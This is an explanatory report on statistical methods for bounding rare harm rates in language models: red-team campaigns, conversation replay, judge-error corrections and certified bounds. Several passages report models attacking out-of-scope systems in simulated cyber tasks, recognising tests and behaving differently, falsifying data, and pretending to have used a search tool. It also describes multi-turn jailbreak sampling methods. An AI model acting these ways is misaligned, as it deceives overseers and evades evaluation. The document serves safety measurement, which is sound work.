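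When attackers succeed, developers usually publish an attack success rate, the share of attempts that produce a harmful output. This is a harm rate under the attacker's distribution of prompts, and it can change greatly with small changes to that distribution. The UK AI Security Institute placed GPT-6 Astra in simulated cybersecurity challenges where internet access seemed to be on by accident. OpenAI reports that the model attacked targets outside the scope of the task in 60 of 499 runs (12%) when the instructions did not mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 (0.4%) when they more explicitly ruled it out. Neither figure estimates how often the model would do this when customers use it.

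*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) provides data on whether a model's failure rate on difficult prompts can serve as a cautious upper limit for its rate in ordinary use. The paper is from OpenAI, which keeps a set of "challenging prompts", real prompts on which earlier models misbehaved. The table compares GPT-5.4's failures on those prompts with its failures in ordinary ChatGPT use.

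| Type of disallowed output | Rate on challenging prompts | Rate in real use, per 100,000 responses | Ratio of the two rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graphic violence | 16.9% | 13.7 | 1,230 |
| Self-harm | 1.3% | 3.7 | 350 |
| Harassment | 21.0% | 63.4 | 330 |
| Hate | 5.7% | 39.0 | 150 |
| Sexual content | 6.7% | 110.2 | 61 |
| Non-violent wrongdoing | 0.0% | 11.4 | 0 |
| Extremism | 0.0% | 4.6 | 0 |

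No single factor converts the failure rate on challenging prompts into the rate in real use. For two kinds of harm, the challenging prompts produced no failures but real use did, so a test built from past failures can miss current ones. The challenging prompts also did not reliably show whether harm rates in real use had risen or fallen. In 13 cases where a rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 between successive models, they indicated the right direction seven times. Three of the six misses concerned extremism, where every model had scored 0.0% on these prompts, so the test could not show a change. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) states that error rates on these prompts do not represent average traffic.

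### What a failed attack shows

A failed campaign is evidence of safety only if it would probably have succeeded on an unsafe model and probably not on a safe one. Kaur expresses this with two probabilities. Let q₁ be the chance that the campaign succeeds against a model with unacceptable risk, and q₀ the chance that it succeeds against a model with acceptable risk. If n independent campaigns all fail, the odds that the model is unsafe are multiplied by

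[(1 − q₁) / (1 − q₀)]^n.

Suppose q₁ is 0.9 and q₀ is 0.1. One failed campaign then multiplies the odds that the model is unsafe by 0.1/0.9, or one ninth, so a 50% probability falls to 10%. A benchmark with no harmful outputs would need about 4,400 prompts to shift the odds between harm rates of 0.1% and 0.05% by the same factor.

If q₁ stays at 0.9 but q₀ is 0.85, a failed campaign multiplies the odds that the model is unsafe by 0.1/0.15, or two thirds, which lowers the probability only from 50% to 40%. Five such failures in a row lower the odds by a factor of 7.6, which is still less than one failure of the more discriminating campaign, even though both campaigns would succeed against an unsafe model 90% of the time. A campaign could succeed against acceptable models as often as 85% of the time if, for instance, the judge counted trivial violations as harm. If q₀ were also 0.9, a failed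 campaign would provide no evidence. Kaur chose these numbers to illustrate the formula and did not measure them.

To measure q₁, a tester needs a positive control, which is a reference model known to have the dangerous capability. The tester runs the same campaign against this model and records how often the campaign succeeds. Otherwise, the tester can't tell whether an attack failed because the target is safe or because the attacker is weak. According to Kaur, laboratories routinely build such reference models but almost never report the success rate on them.

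A few runs against the control are not enough to estimate q₁ precisely. If a campaign succeeds in nine runs out of ten, the estimate of q₁ is 0.9, but its one-sided 95% lower bound is 0.61. With q₁ at 0.61 and q₀ at 0.1, a failed campaign against the real target lowers the odds by a factor of 2.3 instead of nine. Measuring q₀ is harder because it requires a model already known to be acceptable. A tester who can only establish an upper bound on q₀ should use that bound in the formula, which will then understate the evidence. The control must also resemble the unsafe model that the tester is worried about. A model without any safety training is an easy target, so success against it is weak evidence that the campaign would succeed against a model that conceals its faults.

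A single reproduced attack proves that the model can produce the harmful output, without any of these statistical methods. An attacker who suspects a rare weakness can also target it directly, while a random sample would probably miss it. Developers can then fix the fault and add the attack to later tests. For harm that a determined adversary might cause, the attacker's distribution of inputs is also closer to the relevant one than average traffic is. Testers who define such a distribution in advance can compute a certificate for it, as a later section explains.

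### From test prompts to real use

Even a very large random sample of independent prompts bounds the harm rate only for the distribution it was drawn from. Kaur gives an extreme case in which a model fails on one type of request that hardly ever appears in the test but makes up nearly all of real use. The test will almost certainly find no harmful outputs, yet nearly every real conversation will be harmful. The test data cannot rule out this case or milder versions of it. To draw any conclusion about real use, the tester needs a linking assumption about how the test distribution relates to the distribution of real use.

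A simple one is that no input is more than w times as common in real use as in the test. Let Q(x) be the probability of input x in the test and P(x) its probability in use. If P(x) ≤ w × Q(x) for every x, then

harm rate in use = Σ P(x) q(x) ≤ w × Σ Q(x) q(x) = w × harm rate in the test.

Multiplying any upper bound from the test by w therefore gives an upper bound for real use. A test with no failures in 100,000 draws gives a 95% upper bound of 0.003%. With w = 100, the bound for real use is 0.3%, the same as from 1,000 draws from real use with no failures. The model, its safeguards and the judge must also be the same in both settings.

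The value of w is hard to know. It is a maximum over all possible inputs, so one neglected kind of request can make it very large. If users can send something that the test could never contain, w is infinite. This happens with every fixed benchmark, since a list of 520 prompts gives zero probability to everything else that people write. Small differences also multiply over the length of a text. If real users are 5% more likely than the test's prompt generator to produce each word of a 100-word message, they are about 130 times as likely to produce the whole message.

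Comparing broad topics is easier. If medical questions make up 0.5% of the test and 10% of real use, the ratio is 20. A tester could use the largest such ratio over all topics as w, but this works only if the harm rate within each topic is no higher in real use than in the test. Real medical questions may be longer, more emotional or more ambiguous than those a benchmark author writes.

A tester could also allow for a small share d of real traffic that breaks the assumption. If u is the upper bound from the test, the bound for real use becomes w × u + d, because that share adds at most d even if all of it is harmful. To claim a harm rate below one in 10,000, the tester would have to show that d is smaller than that. This takes about 30,000 random real conversations with no violations, and the tester could test the model directly on those conversations instead.

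Kaur compared two public benchmarks of harmful requests, AdvBench and HarmBench, with 9,089 real queries from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a public collection of chatbot conversations. The benchmark prompts had an average similarity to one another of 0.18 when measured by shared words and word pairs, and 0.19 when measured by a neural network's representation of meaning. Their similarity to the real queries was only 0.057 and 0.055, respectively. The two benchmarks were also about as far from each other as from real use on a measure of distance between whole distributions, so agreement between them would not show that either represents real use.

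These figures confirm that the benchmarks don't resemble ordinary traffic, which they were never meant to do. The figures don't give a value for w, because an average similarity can hide a type of request that the benchmarks lack entirely. They also don't show whether the benchmarks resemble real attackers' messages. Kaur knows of no large public collection of such messages and considers building one more urgent than enlarging the existing benchmarks.

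### Replaying real conversations

The most direct fix is to draw test conversations from real use. In December 2025 OpenAI researchers described evaluations built from conversations with models already in public use. Williams and colleagues developed the method and checked its forecasts. They take a random sample of recent conversations, remove identifying information, and cut each one off after a user's message. The new model then writes the next response, and a judge model labels it. The share of responses with a given fault is the forecast of how often that fault will occur after release. Once the model is released, the same judge labels its real conversations, and the researchers compare the rate of the fault there with the forecast.

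OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) used about 1.3 million conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026 and tracked 20 types of misbehaviour. Half of the forecasts were within a factor of 1.5 of the rate observed later. The challenging prompts also covered 13 of the cases in which a harm rate changed by at least a factor of 1.5 between models. Replay indicated the right direction of change in 12 of those cases, and the challenging prompts did so in seven.

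In the main test, the team registered its forecasts for GPT-5.4 in advance, then revised them after the release to include improvements to the method, before looking at the outcomes. The data did not support the hypothesis that replay would be more accurate than assuming that every rate stays the same as for the previous model (p = 0.66). Replay did better for 11 of the 20 types of misbehaviour, but its average score was slightly worse. Many rates had barely changed, which favoured the assumption of no change. Replay was closer for eight of the 11 types whose rates changed by at least a factor of 1.5.

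The largest forecasting error was for calculator hacking, in which the model uses a web browsing tool as a calculator and behaves as though it had searched for something. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 responses, and the observed rate was 35.2, about 21 times the forecast. For disallowed content, the GPT-5.4 forecasts were too low in eight of eleven categories. A replay forecast is a point estimate and can understate the risk. A confidence bound computed from replayed responses would account for sampling error but not for error caused by unrealistic replays.

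To find the source of the errors, Williams and colleagues also replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations with GPT-5.4. Because the model and the conversations were the same, any difference from the observed rates must have come mostly from the replay process, which accounted for most of the largest errors. Replaying GPT-5.4's own conversations instead of the older ones changed the estimates much less, and without replay errors the largest error would have been about 2.5-fold. This is some evidence of how much changes in users and topics matter between two neighbouring releases. It is weaker than a value for w, because it concerns average rates of faults common enough to count. A new feature could also change what people ask much more than these releases did.

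OpenAI has since made the method part of its release process. For GPT-5.6 Sol, it forecast that 8.6 in every 100,000 responses would violate its harassment policy. When OpenAI replayed conversations from the previous model, GPT-5.5, the resulting rates differed from the observed ones by a median factor of 1.2. But the replay process had changed so much that OpenAI could not fairly check its earlier forecasts for GPT-5.5.

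Replay is harder for models that act as agents, running commands and editing files, because the new model's actions need realistic results. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI replayed 54,218 of its employees' coding tasks, with another language model simulating the tools. Astra received 34 flags for serious misbehaviour (0.063%) and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, received 73 (0.135%). Neither model received a flag at the highest severity level, which covers actions that form part of a broader misaligned plan. If the tasks were independent random draws, the simulation faithful and the monitor perfect, zero flags would give a 95% upper bound on the rate of such actions of about one in 18,000 tasks.

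Every replay study leaves out some real use. Williams and colleagues excluded users who had not allowed OpenAI to use their data for improving models, as well as temporary chats, business accounts, programmers' direct access to the models and conversations with attached files. The coding tasks for Astra came from OpenAI's staff and had to include enough saved data to reconstruct the working files. For any use that such filters exclude, w is again infinite. Usage also changes over time, so a sample from one fortnight describes that fortnight best. In the median category, the harm rate varied more from week to week during one model's release than between one model and the next, although changes to the models' instructions may explain part of this.

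Replay is also limited by sample size, like any other random test. OpenAI does not expect its version to measure behaviours rarer than about one in 200,000 messages, and it still relies on red-teaming for those. Even an audit of about 700,000 conversations after GPT-5.4's release could rule out only new types of misbehaviour more common than 0.0029%, or one in 35,000. The rule of three would give a bound of one in 234,000 for a sample of that size. The audit's bound is weaker because it allows for up to ten new types of misbehaviour at once, each of which may go unnoticed until it has occurred ten times.

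Auditors outside the companies have no access to private conversations, but they can replay public ones, such as the million in WildChat that users agreed to share in 2023 and 2024. When Williams and colleagues replayed 100,000 of these, the average error was 2.44-fold, compared with 1.75-fold for OpenAI's recent data. Forecasts based on WildChat were right about which of two models would misbehave less in 63.9% of comparisons, where guessing would give 50%. In a related analysis of more models, Sheahan and Carroll found that 95% of the WildChat forecasts fell within about a factor of 11 of the observed rate. Errors were about 37 times larger for six types of misbehaviour connected with tools and longer tasks than for the rest. Two thirds of the conversations they sampled had at most two user messages, so WildChat contains little of the agentic work that produces those types of misbehaviour.

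### Models that recognise tests

A model can treat a test differently from a real conversation only if the inputs differ, and most tests contain clues that they are tests. Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to classify its own past conversations as real use or evaluation. It labelled 98.9% to 100% of conversations from conventional tests as evaluations, compared with 5.4% of real ones. In its reasoning, it mostly cited obvious features, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file named like one from a programming exercise. Replayed conversations contain fewer clues, and GPT-5.2 labelled only 5.1% of them as evaluations.

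Kaur's extreme case becomes realistic when a model can recognise tests. If the model behaves well whenever it notices a test, its failures are concentrated in conversations without clues, which are rare in testing and common in use. Suppose it overlooks the clues in a share s of the test conversations and misbehaves only in those. A test of n conversations with no harmful outputs then bounds the harm rate in unrecognised conversations at 3/(s × n). With s = 1%, 100,000 such conversations give a bound of 0.3%, which is 100 times higher than if the model recognised none of them as tests, the same increase as from w = 100.

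A model that can identify a test when asked may not think about it unprompted, or act on it. In 1.2% to 26.8% of samples from conventional alignment tests, GPT-5.2 wrote in its reasoning that it was being evaluated, compared with 0.018% in real use. *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026) reports that such awareness has already influenced the results of alignment evaluations based on behaviour. When Apollo Research, an independent evaluator, tested GPT-6 Astra for deception and sabotage, the model's reasoning mentioned being tested in 41% of samples at one setting and 51% at a higher one. In one task, the model falsified data in only 17 of 10,000 runs. Apollo concluded that, with so much awareness and only three days of testing, low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence for or against the model's alignment.

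Awareness of being tested can also make a model look worse than it is. In the UK AI Security Institute's simulated cybersecurity challenges, Astra often considered that its surroundings might be fake. If it attacked outside targets only when it correctly believed they were simulated, the 12% rate would be much weaker evidence about how it would treat real systems. The institute had not settled this question when OpenAI published its results. Other developers' models have wrongly described real systems as simulated before taking actions outside their task, so a model's claim that a system is simulated is not reassuring by itself.

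Kaur considers a model that adopts a single policy of good behaviour once it infers that it is being tested. Every test conversation then depends on that policy, so however many are run, they can reveal no more about the model's underlying safety than the policy does. A positive control without this habit does not help either, because the attack will succeed more often against it than against an equally dangerous model that recognises the test.

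Replaying real conversations makes models less likely to recognize a test, but it works less reliably for agents. In the replayed coding tasks, Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being tested in 9.6% of cases and GPT-5.6 Sol's in 2.8%, compared with 0.76% in the original traffic, which came from a mixture of models. OpenAI puts more weight on a direct comparison of real and simulated versions of the same task, in which a judge model mistook the simulated version for the real one 42.6% of the time. Perfect realism would give 50%. When OpenAI left out every task in which either model's reasoning mentioned a test, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol, which makes it less likely that recognition explains the difference between the two models. Astra's own harm rate remains uncertain because this check misses any recognition that is absent from the written reasoning. Astra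 tends to write shorter and less informative reasoning than Sol, and it is better at controlling what that reasoning contains.

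## How grading errors distort rare-event estimates

Even a perfectly random sample of real conversations gives a misleading harm rate if the judge labels some of them wrongly. Two numbers describe a judge's errors. The sensitivity s is the probability that it flags a harmful output, and the false positive rate f is the probability that it flags a harmless one. If p is the true harm rate, the share of all outputs that the judge flags, or apparent rate, is

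a = s × p + f × (1 − p).

When harm is rare, a judge's false positives can far outnumber its true positives, because almost every output is harmless and any of them could be wrongly flagged. Suppose the true rate of harm is one in 100,000, and the judge has a sensitivity of 0.9 and a false positive rate of one in 1,000. Among a million responses, the judge flags nine of the ten harmful ones and about 1,000 harmless ones. About 99% of its flags are false, and the apparent rate of harm is about 100 times the true rate.

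*SARSteer* (2025), which presents a method for safeguarding models that take audio input, compares its judge with human labels on 500 responses. The judge missed 3 of 186 unsafe responses and flagged 43 of 314 safe ones, a false positive rate of 13.7%. The paper therefore treats its measured attack success rates as upper bounds, which is plausible when a third of the responses are unsafe. If only one response in 100,000 were harmful, the same judge would raise nearly 14,000 false alarms for each harmful response. Its false positive rate would probably be lower in everyday use, since it tended to flag safe answers on dangerous-sounding topics.

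### Correcting the apparent rate

The formula for the apparent rate can also be written as a = f + (s − f) × p. Solving for p gives

p = (a − f) / (s − f).

Statisticians call this the Rogan-Gladen correction, after Rogan and Gladen's 1978 paper on screening tests. To use it, a tester estimates s and f by running the judge on outputs people have already labelled.

For rare harms, the numerator, a − f, is a tiny difference between two much larger numbers. In the example, a is 0.1009% and f is 0.1000%. A tester who estimates f as 0.09% gets a harm rate 12 times too high, and one who estimates it as 0.11% gets a negative harm rate. Errors in the sensitivity, s, matter much less. Using 0.8 instead of 0.9 raises the estimate by only an eighth. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) shows that, for a related estimator, a small error in f biases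 the result (1 − p)/p times as much as an equal error in s, or about 100,000 times as much here.

The number of human labels this takes follows from a variance formula that Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026), in *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, give for the corrected rate:

[ a(1 − a)/M + p² × s(1 − s)/n₁ + (1 − p)² × f(1 − f)/n₀ ] / (s − f)².

Here M is the number of outputs that only the judge has labelled, and n₁ and n₀ are the numbers of harmful and harmless outputs that people have labelled. A larger M shrinks only the first term. With unlimited machine labels, reducing the standard error even to the size of the harm rate itself still takes about 12 million human-labelled harmless outputs. Estimating the harm rate to within half its value, with 95% confidence, takes about 190 million.

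Without the judge, 100,000 human labels on a random sample would give the first of these standard errors. The correction needs about 120 times as many. For rare harms, the correction saves labels only if f is below roughly s² × p, which is 0.8 in 100,000 in the example.

Correcting a judge's verdicts often doesn't save human labels, even when errors are common. Choi and colleagues tested 56 pairings of a model with a judge on MMLU-Pro, a set of exam questions with known answers. The correction would have saved human labels in only six pairings, and in none on a second benchmark that includes images. Claude Sonnet 5 judged GPT-5.5's answers correctly 84% of the time, but correcting its verdicts would have taken four times as many human labels as checking a random sample of answers. These figures are optimistic because they leave out the work of finding enough wrong answers for calibration.

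### Prediction-powered inference

Another way to combine many machine labels with few human ones does not require separate estimates of s and f. The judge labels a large random sample, and people label a small one that the judge labels too. The estimate is

judge's flag rate in the large sample − average of (judge's label − human label) in the small sample,

where a label is 1 for harmful and 0 for harmless. The second term measures how much the judge overcounts. *Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023) introduced this method, which is right on average however bad the judge is, provided that both samples come from the same distribution.

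A single estimate can still be far off. If the harm rate is 0.001% (one in 100,000), a sample of 1,000 human-labeled outputs has a 99% chance of containing no harmful ones. In that case, the estimated harm rate in the example is 0.101% if the judge raised no false alarms in the sample, 0.001% if it raised one, and −0.099% if it raised two.

A refinement called PPI++ multiplies the judge's contribution by a weight λ:

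human harm rate in the small sample + λ × (judge's flag rate in the large sample − its flag rate in the small one).

Setting λ to 1 gives the original method, and setting it to 0 ignores the judge. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) proved in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* that, for yes-or-no labels and large samples, PPI++ with the best λ ties with maximum likelihood for the lowest variance among the methods they compared. The original method has the next lowest variance, and the Rogan-Gladen correction has the highest. For the example, their formulas give the following numbers of human labels needed to reach a standard error equal to the harm rate, assuming unlimited machine labels.

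| Method | Human labels needed |
|---|---|
| Human labels alone | 100,000 |
| PPI++ with the best λ | 99,200 |
| Original prediction-powered inference | 10 million |
| Rogan-Gladen correction | 12.4 million |

The best method thus saves less than 1% of the labels. The saving depends on ρ², the squared correlation between the judge's labels and the human ones, which Shen and colleagues write as

ρ² = (s − f)² × p(1 − p) / [a(1 − a)].

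With unlimited machine labels, the variance falls by the fraction ρ², which is 0.008 in the example. Arawjo suggests as a rule of thumb that a judge with ρ² below 0.2 is too poor to use. At this harm rate and sensitivity, a judge would need a false positive rate below about one in 32,000 to reach 0.2.

In practice the tester must estimate λ from the labelled sample. If that sample contains no harmful outputs, the estimated correlation is zero, and so is λ. The estimated harm rate and its standard error are then also zero, which gives the same meaningless zero-width interval as the normal approximation after a test that finds no harmful outputs. The exact bound of 3/n from the human labels is still valid, but the machine labels do not tighten it.

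Published comparisons of these methods mostly concern much more common events. For example, Chen and colleagues simulated true rates from 10% to 90%. Shen and colleagues developed a version that restricts s and f to ranges estimated from the human labels. It reduced the mean squared error by up to 9%, or about 30% when they also grouped outputs by the judge's confidence. But a labelled sample with no harmful outputs contains no information about s, so the permitted range for s would run from 12.5% to 87.5%.

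Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026) use a calibrated judge in *Noisy but Valid* to test whether a failure rate is below a chosen threshold (25% in their main illustration). Their guarantee limits the chance of passing an unsafe model to 5% plus a term that shrinks with the square root of the number of human-labelled failures. With only a few such failures, that term could exceed 5%. They acknowledge that their normal approximations may be inaccurate for rare failures and suggest Clopper-Pearson bounds instead.

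### Reusing a calibration on another model

Measuring a judge's error rates on one model's outputs and reusing them for the next model saves on expensive human labels, but it works only if the judge makes the same errors on both. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, tested this shortcut on MMLU-Pro with two small models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B. In biology, Gemma's true accuracy was 4.8 percentage points higher than Qwen's. Gemma's estimated accuracy was 12.7 points lower than Qwen's based on the raw verdicts of one judge, Mistral Large. A Rogan-Gladen correction with a shared calibration increased the error, giving an estimate 33 points lower, with a 95% interval from 19 to 49 points lower.

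Calibrating on each model separately removed the confident error, but the Rogan-Gladen interval ran from −64 to +53 points. PPI++ got the direction of the difference right but overstated its size, at 14.9 points. Fiedler recommends reporting s − f for each model and the difference between the models, and weakening the claim if s − f is low or differs much between them. In mathematics, these checks looked acceptable, yet the shared calibration produced a confident difference between two models of almost equal accuracy.

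For rare harms, the same checks would give even less warning. Suppose a new model discusses dangerous topics at more length before refusing, and the judge's false positive rate rises from 0.10% to 0.12%. s − f stays close to 0.9, but a correction that uses the old false positive rate gives a harm rate 23 times too high. A fall in the false positive rate could hide a real increase in harm. Such changes are likely in red-teaming. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) found that judges with high scores on standard data can become unreliable when the attack or the model changes.

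### Harms that the judge misses

The simplest remedy for false positives is to have people check every flag. In the example this means about 1,000 checks per million responses, after which only the nine real harms remain. The share of outputs with a confirmed flag then estimates s × p instead of p, because the harms that the judge missed are still uncounted. If n outputs produce no confirmed flags, the 95% upper bound is

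s × p ≤ 3/n, so p ≤ 3/(s × n).

If a perfect judge finds no harmful outputs among n samples, the 95% upper bound on the rate of harmful outputs is about 3/n. The bound rises only to 3.3/n if the judge has a sensitivity of 0.9, but it rises to 15/n if the judge catches one harmful output in five. With that weaker judge, a million outputs with no confirmed flags give the same bound as 200,000 outputs under a perfect judge.

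Mohl, Gardner-Challis and colleagues (2026) choose sample sizes consistent with this formula in *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks*. To rule out a flaw that affects more than 5% of transcripts, they require about 75 transcripts in which human reviewers find no flaw, assuming the reviewers catch 80% of flaws. With an automated scanner that catches half, they require 120.

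The judge's sensitivity is also an estimate. Suppose the judge catches 45 of 50 known harmful outputs. Splitting the permitted 5% error equally between the two estimates gives a lower bound of 0.78 for the sensitivity and an upper bound of 3.7/n for the rate of confirmed harm. Dividing the second by the first gives an upper bound of 4.7/n for the harm rate. If the judge catches only 10 of the 50, the upper bound for the harm rate is 37/n.

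Those 50 outputs must resemble the harms that the model produces. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) found judges generally poor at recognising unsafe advice in regulated fields such as finance, and better with explicit harms such as violence. If testers measured sensitivity on violent outputs, finding no harmful financial advice would therefore look more reassuring than it should. Testers also can't use harms that the judge found, because it flagged all of them by definition.

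*Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) measured how often automated grading missed defects in a deployed agent that takes food and drink orders. A program generated random test conversations of five to nine customer messages in English and Mandarin, a language model judged them, and an analyst read the full transcripts. In one batch of 100 conversations, the automated pass/fail check flagged nothing, while the analyst confirmed 23 distinct defects. In an earlier batch, the check caught two of nine recurring problems, or 22%, with a 95% interval of 6% to 55%. Typical problems were items the customer had not ordered and orders placed without clear confirmation.

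The language model had flagged many of these problems. It wrote notes about suspected bugs in 125 of 220 conversations, but the pass/fail check didn't use its notes or scores. The check failed a conversation only if the agent crashed, gave no response or broke a fixed rule. The study is therefore weak evidence about how well language models recognise defects, but it shows that a tester has to measure the sensitivity of the whole system, from the judge to the final report.

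If a system raises no flags, no correction can recover the true harm rate. With a = 0, the Rogan-Gladen formula gives a harm rate of zero or less. The bound 3/(s × n) also fails, because catching none of 23 defects is consistent with a sensitivity of zero. Zhang and colleagues calculate that a reported defect rate of 10% could mean a true rate of 29% to 56%. This range is only a rough illustration, because they treat the share of recurring problems caught as the share of defective conversations caught.

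Human reviewers also miss problems. When two annotators independently read 80 of these conversations, one found defects in 15 and the other in nine, with eight in common. If reviewers recognise 80% of the harms that a judge with a sensitivity of 0.9 passes to them, the combined sensitivity is 0.72, and finding no harms in n outputs gives an upper bound of 4.2/n.

### Auditing the outputs that the judge did not flag

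A complete audit reviews every flag and a random sample of the unflagged outputs. The tester then adds the two parts:

harm rate = confirmed flags / n + (1 − a) × share of harmful outputs in the unflagged sample.

Suppose reviewers confirm the nine harmful responses that a judge flagged among a million, and find nothing harmful in 10,000 random unflagged ones. The 95% upper bound on the harmful share of unflagged responses is 0.03%, so the batch contains at least nine harmful responses and, with 95% confidence, at most about 309. Reviewing 10,000 random responses without a judge and finding none harmful would give about the same upper limit. But the judge's flags helped reviewers find nine harmful responses. If those were the only ones in the batch, a random review of 10,000 would miss them all about 90% of the time.

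Reviewing even a small random sample of the unflagged conversations protects against the kind of failure that Zhang and colleagues found. If a fifth of these conversations are defective, reading 14 of them gives a 96% chance of finding at least one defective conversation. Testers can also increase sensitivity by using several judges and flagging every conversation that at least one of them flags. When Mohl and colleagues combined two scanners for ambiguous answer formats this way, they reached a sensitivity of 0.61, compared with 0.25 and 0.45 for the scanners separately. The extra false alarms take time to review but do not bias the estimate if people check every flag.

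If the judge gives each output a score, reviewers can focus on the scores where the judge is most likely to miss harm. They divide the outputs into bands by score, draw a random sample from each band, and weight each band's harm rate by its share of all outputs. *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores* (2026) notes that the scores affect only which outputs people review, while the averages use only human labels. A badly calibrated score therefore makes the estimate less precise without biasing it. *An AI-powered Tool for Central Bank Business Liaisons* (2025) tested this method on business interviews, using 600 reviewed passages, 60 from each of ten score bands. The standard deviation of the estimated sensitivity was 0.014, compared with 0.034 for a simple random sample.

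Labeling the same number of answers in each confidence band is not always best. When Choi and colleagues used 200 labels to estimate GPT-5.5's accuracy on MMLU-Pro, the typical error was 4.6 percentage points with equal numbers per band and 2.5 points with numbers proportional to band size. Most answers were in a few large bands, and equal allocation put too few labels in those bands.

When harmful responses are rare, the tester has to choose between finding the judge's misses and bounding their rate. In the example, the judge misses one harmful response per million. Reviewing the 10,000 highest-scoring unflagged responses will find it if it is among them, while reviewing 10,000 at random would find it only 1% of the time. But reviewing only high scores leaves about 989,000 responses unexamined. Splitting the reviews equally between the high scores and a random sample of the rest gives a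 95% upper bound of 0.06% on the miss rate in the rest, twice the bound from reviewing 10,000 random unflagged responses.

Testers can also adjust the sampling as labels arrive. *Pro-Active Inference* (Wu, Nair and colleagues, 2026) uses a model to choose the next item to label. Its estimate remains unbiased because every unlabelled item keeps a known minimum chance of selection. Each label is weighted in inverse proportion to its chance of selection, so a single harmful output from a sparsely sampled low-score band can multiply the estimated harm rate. If reviewers of 1,000 random unflagged responses in the example drew the one that the judge missed, it would stand for 999 others, and the estimate would rise from nine harmful responses per million to about 1,008.

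## Certified bounds over a defined distribution of conversations

Benchmarks are not random samples, and outside testers can't sample a company's private traffic. They can, however, write an input distribution themselves, as a program that generates random prompts or conversations. A certificate is a confidence bound on the harm rate over a distribution defined in this way. Producing one takes five steps:

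1. Write down the input distribution, including the number of turns and the rule for choosing each message.
2. Draw n inputs from it independently.
3. Run the model on each input.
4. Have a judge label each response or conversation as harmful or harmless.
5. Compute a binomial confidence interval (usually Clopper-Pearson) from the number of harmful results.

The tester only has to send prompts and read responses, so the method works on closed models as well as open ones.

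The approach began with social bias. Chaudhary, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Certifying Counterfactual Bias in LLMs*, presented a system called LLMCert-B, which checks whether a model responds differently to prompts that are identical except for, say, the gender of the person they mention. For each sample, the program draws a random prefix and puts it in front of every prompt in the set. The certificate is an interval for

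Pr[ D(L(P₁), …, L(Pₛ)) = 0 ],

where P₁ to Pₛ are the prompts with the prefix attached, L(P) is the model's response to P, and D is a bias detector that returns 0 when it finds no bias. The prefixes came from three distributions: random tokens, random mixtures of instructions from known jailbreaks, and a jailbreak with random noise added to its numerical representation inside the model. Each certificate used 50 prefixes and 95% confidence.

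Randomising the prefix exposed failures in GPT-4 that a fixed prefix had missed. On 250 prompt sets about professions, its responses were unbiased 99.8% of the time with no prefix and 99.9% with the original version of the main jailbreak. With random mixtures built around that jailbreak, the certified interval for the probability of an unbiased response averaged 80% to 96%. On 48 prompt sets about racial stereotypes, randomising instead weakened the attack on Mistral-7B. Its responses were unbiased 72.9% of the time with the original jailbreak, but the average interval for the mixtures was 85% to 99%. A distribution built around a strong attack can therefore be weaker than the attack, and the certificate describes average behaviour under the distribution, not the worst case. The detector used for the profession prompts was also a weak point, agreeing with people in only 76% of cases.

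### Conversations as paths through a graph

*How Catastrophic is Your LLM?* (Wang, Chaudhary and colleagues, 2025) extended the method to whole conversations with a system called C3LLM. The researchers started from 68 harmful goals in the HarmBench benchmark, 28 involving chemical or biological harm and 40 involving cybercrime. For each goal, three language models wrote related but less harmful questions, and the researchers kept 100. These questions are the nodes of a graph. An edge connects two questions if their similarity in meaning, on a standard measure, is between 0.4 and 0.8, so neighbours are related but not near-copies.

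A conversation consists of five different questions from the graph. It counts as harmful if the judge, GPT-4o, finds that at least one of the five responses reveals the information the goal asks for. C3LLM has four ways of choosing the questions:

- Random node ignores the edges and picks each question at random from those not yet used. Each question also has a 20% chance of getting a randomly assembled jailbreak in front of it.
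- The plain graph path picks the last question at random and works backwards along the edges, so that each question is related to the next.
- The graph path with a harmful ending does the same, but the last question must closely resemble the harmful goal.
- Adaptive with rejection follows the edges forwards and reacts to the model. After an answer, it gives 2.5 times as much weight to neighbouring questions at least as close to the goal. After a refusal, it gives the extra weight to questions further away.

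A specification pairs a goal with one of these distributions, and each specification gets its own interval, computed from 50 sampled conversations. For one model, this adds up to 272 specifications, 13,600 conversations and 68,000 questions.

In the adaptive distribution, the second question depends on the first reply, so the messages within a conversation are not independent. The conversations can still be independent of each other, which is all the binomial interval requires, because it treats each whole conversation as one trial. *Lumos* (Chaudhary, Jain and colleagues, 2025) requires that every conversation start from the same state with fresh random numbers, and that the judge and other tools neither remember earlier conversations nor change during the test. Each conversation then has the same probability of ending in harm, however much its messages depend on one another.

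A human attacker who applies lessons from one conversation to the next breaks these conditions, so Kaur counts a whole red-teaming campaign as one trial. A company could also break them accidentally by updating the model partway through the test or restricting an account after several harmful requests.

### Results for six models

The table gives 95% intervals for the percentage of conversations with a harmful response. Each interval runs from the median lower bound to the median upper bound over all goals in that domain.

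| Domain and model | Random node with jailbreaks | Plain graph path | Graph path, harmful ending | Adaptive with rejection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Chemical and biological** | | | | |
| Nova Premier | 0.5–13.7 | 0.1–10.6 | 1.3–16.5 | 0.5–13.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.1–10.6 | 0.1–10.6 | 0.1–10.6 | 0.1–10.6 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 2.8–20.5 | 7.2–29.1 | 4.5–24.3 | 10.1–33.7 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 21.2–48.8 | 11.6–35.9 | 19.5–46.7 | 14.6–40.3 |
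| DeepSeek-R1 | 55.4–82.1 | 22.1–49.8 | 22.9–50.8 | 21.2–48.8 |
| Mistral Large | 55.4–82.1 | 31.8–60.7 | 43.2–71.8 | 45.2–73.5 |
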